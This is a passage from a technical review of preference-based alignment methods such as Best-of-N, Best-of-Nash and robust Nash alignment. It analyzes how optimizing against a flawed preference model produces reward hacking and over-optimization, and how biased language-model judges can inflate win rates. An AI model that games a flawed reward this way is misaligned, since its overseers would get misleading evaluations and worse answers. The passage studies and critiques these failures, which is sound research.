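| 4 | 0.4% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 99.7% | 77.1% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | over 99.9% | 35.9% |

This preference model is right on 99.8% of random pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw. Quality still peaks at about 32 samples and then collapses.

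Hosseini and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking because it reduces preferences to a single number. Computing an equilibrium doesn't remove the problem, because the equilibrium is based on the preference model's predictions. In this example, the preference model predicts that the flawed response is a Condorcet winner, so Best-of-Nash returns that response whenever it is among the candidates.

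Training amplifies the same mistake. Ten rounds of the distillation described above would raise the flawed response's probability from 0.1% to 64%, just as they did for the good one. If the flaw is a stylistic habit, such as unwarranted confidence, training can also spread it to prompts where the base model would never have shown it.

### Coverage with scores and with general preferences

Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues analyzed how errors limit selection with a scalar reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). As Hosseini and colleagues summarize the result, the smallest loss that any algorithm can guarantee, compared with a chosen policy, is proportional to

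(reward error) · √(coverage of the chosen policy).

A policy's coverage is how many times more likely its responses are, on average, under the policy than under the base model. For general preferences, the corresponding quantity is the preference error multiplied by universal coverage, the largest coverage of any policy.

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose the error is 0.01 and the chosen policy always returns a response that the base model produces with probability 0.01. The policy's coverage is 100, so the scalar formula gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Now suppose the base model can also produce some piece of nonsense with probability one in a million. This doesn't change the scalar result, but it makes universal coverage at least a million, so the formula for general preferences gives at least 10,000.

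The duality gap covers every possible opponent, so it depends on the preference model's errors about every possible response, including nonsensical ones. Because these are errors about pairs, each of the two policies contributes a square-root factor, and multiplying the two makes the dependence linear. Comparing the two results therefore shows that protection against every opponent is harder to guarantee than a good result against one chosen policy. It doesn't show that a pairwise model selects worse responses than a reward model.

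Audrey Huang and colleagues also proved that, for general scalar rewards, Best-of-N falls short of the best achievable guarantee because a large N leads to reward hacking. They proposed a selector that penalizes the χ² divergence from the base model. This divergence equals coverage minus one, so the penalty limits coverage, which magnifies the error.

### A reply based on win rates

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that this criticism of Best-of-N depends on how the earlier analysis measured quality. (Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) That analysis used average reward to measure performance and squared error to measure the reward model's accuracy. But multiplying every reward by ten changes the squared error without changing which response Best-of-N returns. Also, nobody observes the true reward of an open-ended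 answer, only which of two answers people prefer.

Sriraman and Block instead measure performance by win rate against the base model, and reward error by how often the reward model puts two random responses in the wrong order. They prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal under these measures. This may explain why, as they report, tuned Best-of-N mostly did better than the χ² method in the 2025 paper's experiments, or did as well with fewer samples.

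A poorly chosen N is still dangerous. The flawed reward in the earlier example misorders only 0.2% of pairs, yet fails with 1,024 samples. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a penalized selector whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. For a cutoff M, its penalty is based on

(π's probability of responses it makes at least M times likelier) − M · (the base model's probability of those responses).

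Suppose a policy returns a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its coverage is about 10,000, so its χ² penalty would be severe. With M = 64, the new measure is only about 0.1. Sriraman and Block prove that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

Their reply makes a good case for tuned Best-of-N with a reward model, but it assumes a true score exists, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences. A win rate also counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss. Tuning N requires reliable judgments too. In the example above, the win rates at 32 and 64 samples differ by only 1.5 points, far too little to detect with 100 prompts.

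### Penalties and cautious selection

Developers who train a language model on a preference model's predictions usually rely on the KL penalty to limit over-optimization. Suppose again that a response has probability 0.001 and the preference model wrongly predicts that it will always win. If the other responses tie, the regularized Nash policy returns this response 12.9% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 95.7% with τ = 0.05. The penalty would limit a rare response that really did always win by the same amount, so weakening it makes both the wrongly favored and the truly better responses more common.

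The penalty also limits the damage from small errors spread over many responses. A result in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* implies that if two preference models' predicted win rates differ by at most d, the KL divergence between their regularized Nash policies is at most (d/τ)². For d = 0.02, this bound is 0.04 with τ = 0.1 and 4 with τ = 0.01. Lee and colleagues prove a similar bound for the penalized duality gap. Their bound shrinks with the square of the estimation error when there is a penalty, but only roughly in proportion to the error when there isn't.

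Some selection methods also guard against faulty preference models. The two penalized methods above penalize responses that the base model finds unlikely. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Yu, Wu and Block that ranks responses by a lower confidence bound, so uncertainty about a response lowers its rank. Best-of-Nash has no such protection, but a developer could add it by penalizing policies for moving away from an equal mixture of the samples. If the preference model favored one flawed response among 64 samples and rated the rest as evenly matched, a penalty weight of 0.2 would reduce the chance of returning the flawed response from 100% to 16%. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test this penalty, and it would suppress a truly outstanding response just as much.

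### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, make errors in the preference model part of the game. The opponent chooses a policy and may also alter the predicted win probabilities:

max over π of ( min over π′ and over P in U of P_τ(π ≻ π′) ).

The uncertainty set U contains every table of win probabilities whose KL divergence from the model's predictions, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. The opponent can use all of ρ on one comparison or spread it over many.

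Turning a majority of 1/2 + s into a tie costs −½ · log(1 − 4s²).

| Predicted majority | Budget needed to turn it into a tie |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0008 |
| 61.7% | 0.028 |
| 75% | 0.144 |
| 99% | 1.61 |

A robust policy therefore avoids relying on narrow majorities, which a little noise could reverse. It protects much less against a model that is confidently wrong. In small test games, Ahmed and colleagues trained with budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, which are too small to overturn a 99% prediction in favor of a flawed response.

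Finding the worst combination of opponent and table is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve a substitute game that penalizes the opponent for changing the table. The substitute never overstates the worst-case result and understates it by at most ρ · γ_min, plus a small truncation error, where γ_min is the smallest penalty allowed. But the convergence proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ). With the test games' τ of 0.05 and budget ρ of 0.2, this bound is at least 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless a further condition holds. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

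The 60 test games each had a three-way cycle with one narrow majority (51.5% to 54%) and two large ones (75% to 90%). Robust training improved the worst-case payoff in every game when the evaluation used the same budget as training. The average gain was 0.016 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.049 for a budget of 0.4. But the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 was too cautious when the evaluation budget was only 0.05, and it did worse than the non-robust policy in all 60 games. By the formula above, a budget of 0.2 can erase any majority below about 79%, although the paper describes the large majorities as untouchable.

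Ahmed and colleagues also used the method for selection. They generated eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts, simulated three groups of annotators, and compared the robust policy with the non-robust one as they changed the groups' weights. The robust policy matched or beat the non-robust one under 77% to 99% of the reweighted preferences, depending on the settings. That measure is generous, because two identical policies would score 100%.

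For training, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize posts, using PairRM as the preference model and Nash-MD-PG as the baseline. Three language models that took no part in training compared the summaries on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the robust model's win rates.

| Training budget ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
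| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six results are well above 50%, so the robust model probably produced better summaries by these judges' standards. The reason is less certain, because the robust method also trained its opponent, whereas Nash-MD-PG uses a mixture, and the table reports no repeated training runs. Preference cycles probably contributed little, since only 1.4% of triples were cyclic under PairRM.

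### Risk-sensitive preference games

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* changes the payoff but not the preference model. A risk-sensitive game replaces the plain average of a response's win probabilities with a payoff that gives more weight to the opponents against which the response does worst. One such payoff, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases. Suppose y beats every opponent 60% of the time, while z beats two-thirds of opponents 90% of the time and always loses to the rest. Both average 60%, but over the worst third of opponents y scores 60% and z scores zero.

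The paper proves that one policy can still find this game's equilibrium by playing against itself if the KL penalty is strong enough for the chosen payoff. Most of these payoffs are hard to estimate without bias when only a few opponents are sampled, so the researchers add a running correction.

The language models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts for the training method online IPO, with and without its most successful risk adjustment.

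| Prompts | No risk adjustment | With risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 37.1% ± 9.5 |
| Helpfulness and safety conflict | 33.8% ± 9.7 | 40.3% ± 8.9 |
| Severe harm | 57.2% ± 5.7 | 60.9% ± 4.8 |
| Mild harm | 50.8% ± 7.0 | 53.6% ± 7.1 |

Each figure rests on 12 or 13 prompts out of 100, and the error ranges overlap. The paper says risk adjustment consistently improves the worst results, but over the worst quarter of prompts, its five risk-adjusted models beat the unadjusted one in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Risk adjustment also isn't designed to prevent over-optimization. If the preference model wrongly predicts that a flawed response beats every opponent, that response has no predicted bad cases, so the risk-sensitive game favors it too.

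### Measuring over-optimization on both routes

In their direct test, Hosseini and colleagues used the same pairwise model for training and selection, but they used only one training run and one sample size, so they couldn't measure over-optimization in either method. They separately tested different sample sizes, but only up to 64, where the flawed model in the example above would have done little visible harm.

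To measure over-optimization, researchers would have to keep strengthening both methods until one of them got worse. They could select from thousands of samples, save many versions of the model during a long training run, and compare the preference model's predicted win rates with people's actual choices.

The choices should come from people because a language-model judge may share the preference model's biases. If both favor long, confident answers, the measured win rate can keep rising while people like the answers less. With 1,024 samples in the example above, a judge that also favored the flawed response would give a win rate over 99.9%, when the true rate was 36%. Hosseini and colleagues told their judge to ignore length and style, but they don't report checking that it did, and reversing the order of the responses corrects only for position. Using judges from several model families,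 as Ahmed and colleagues did, can expose a bias found in only one of them, but if they all share a bias with the preference model, responses that exploit it would still be rated as better.
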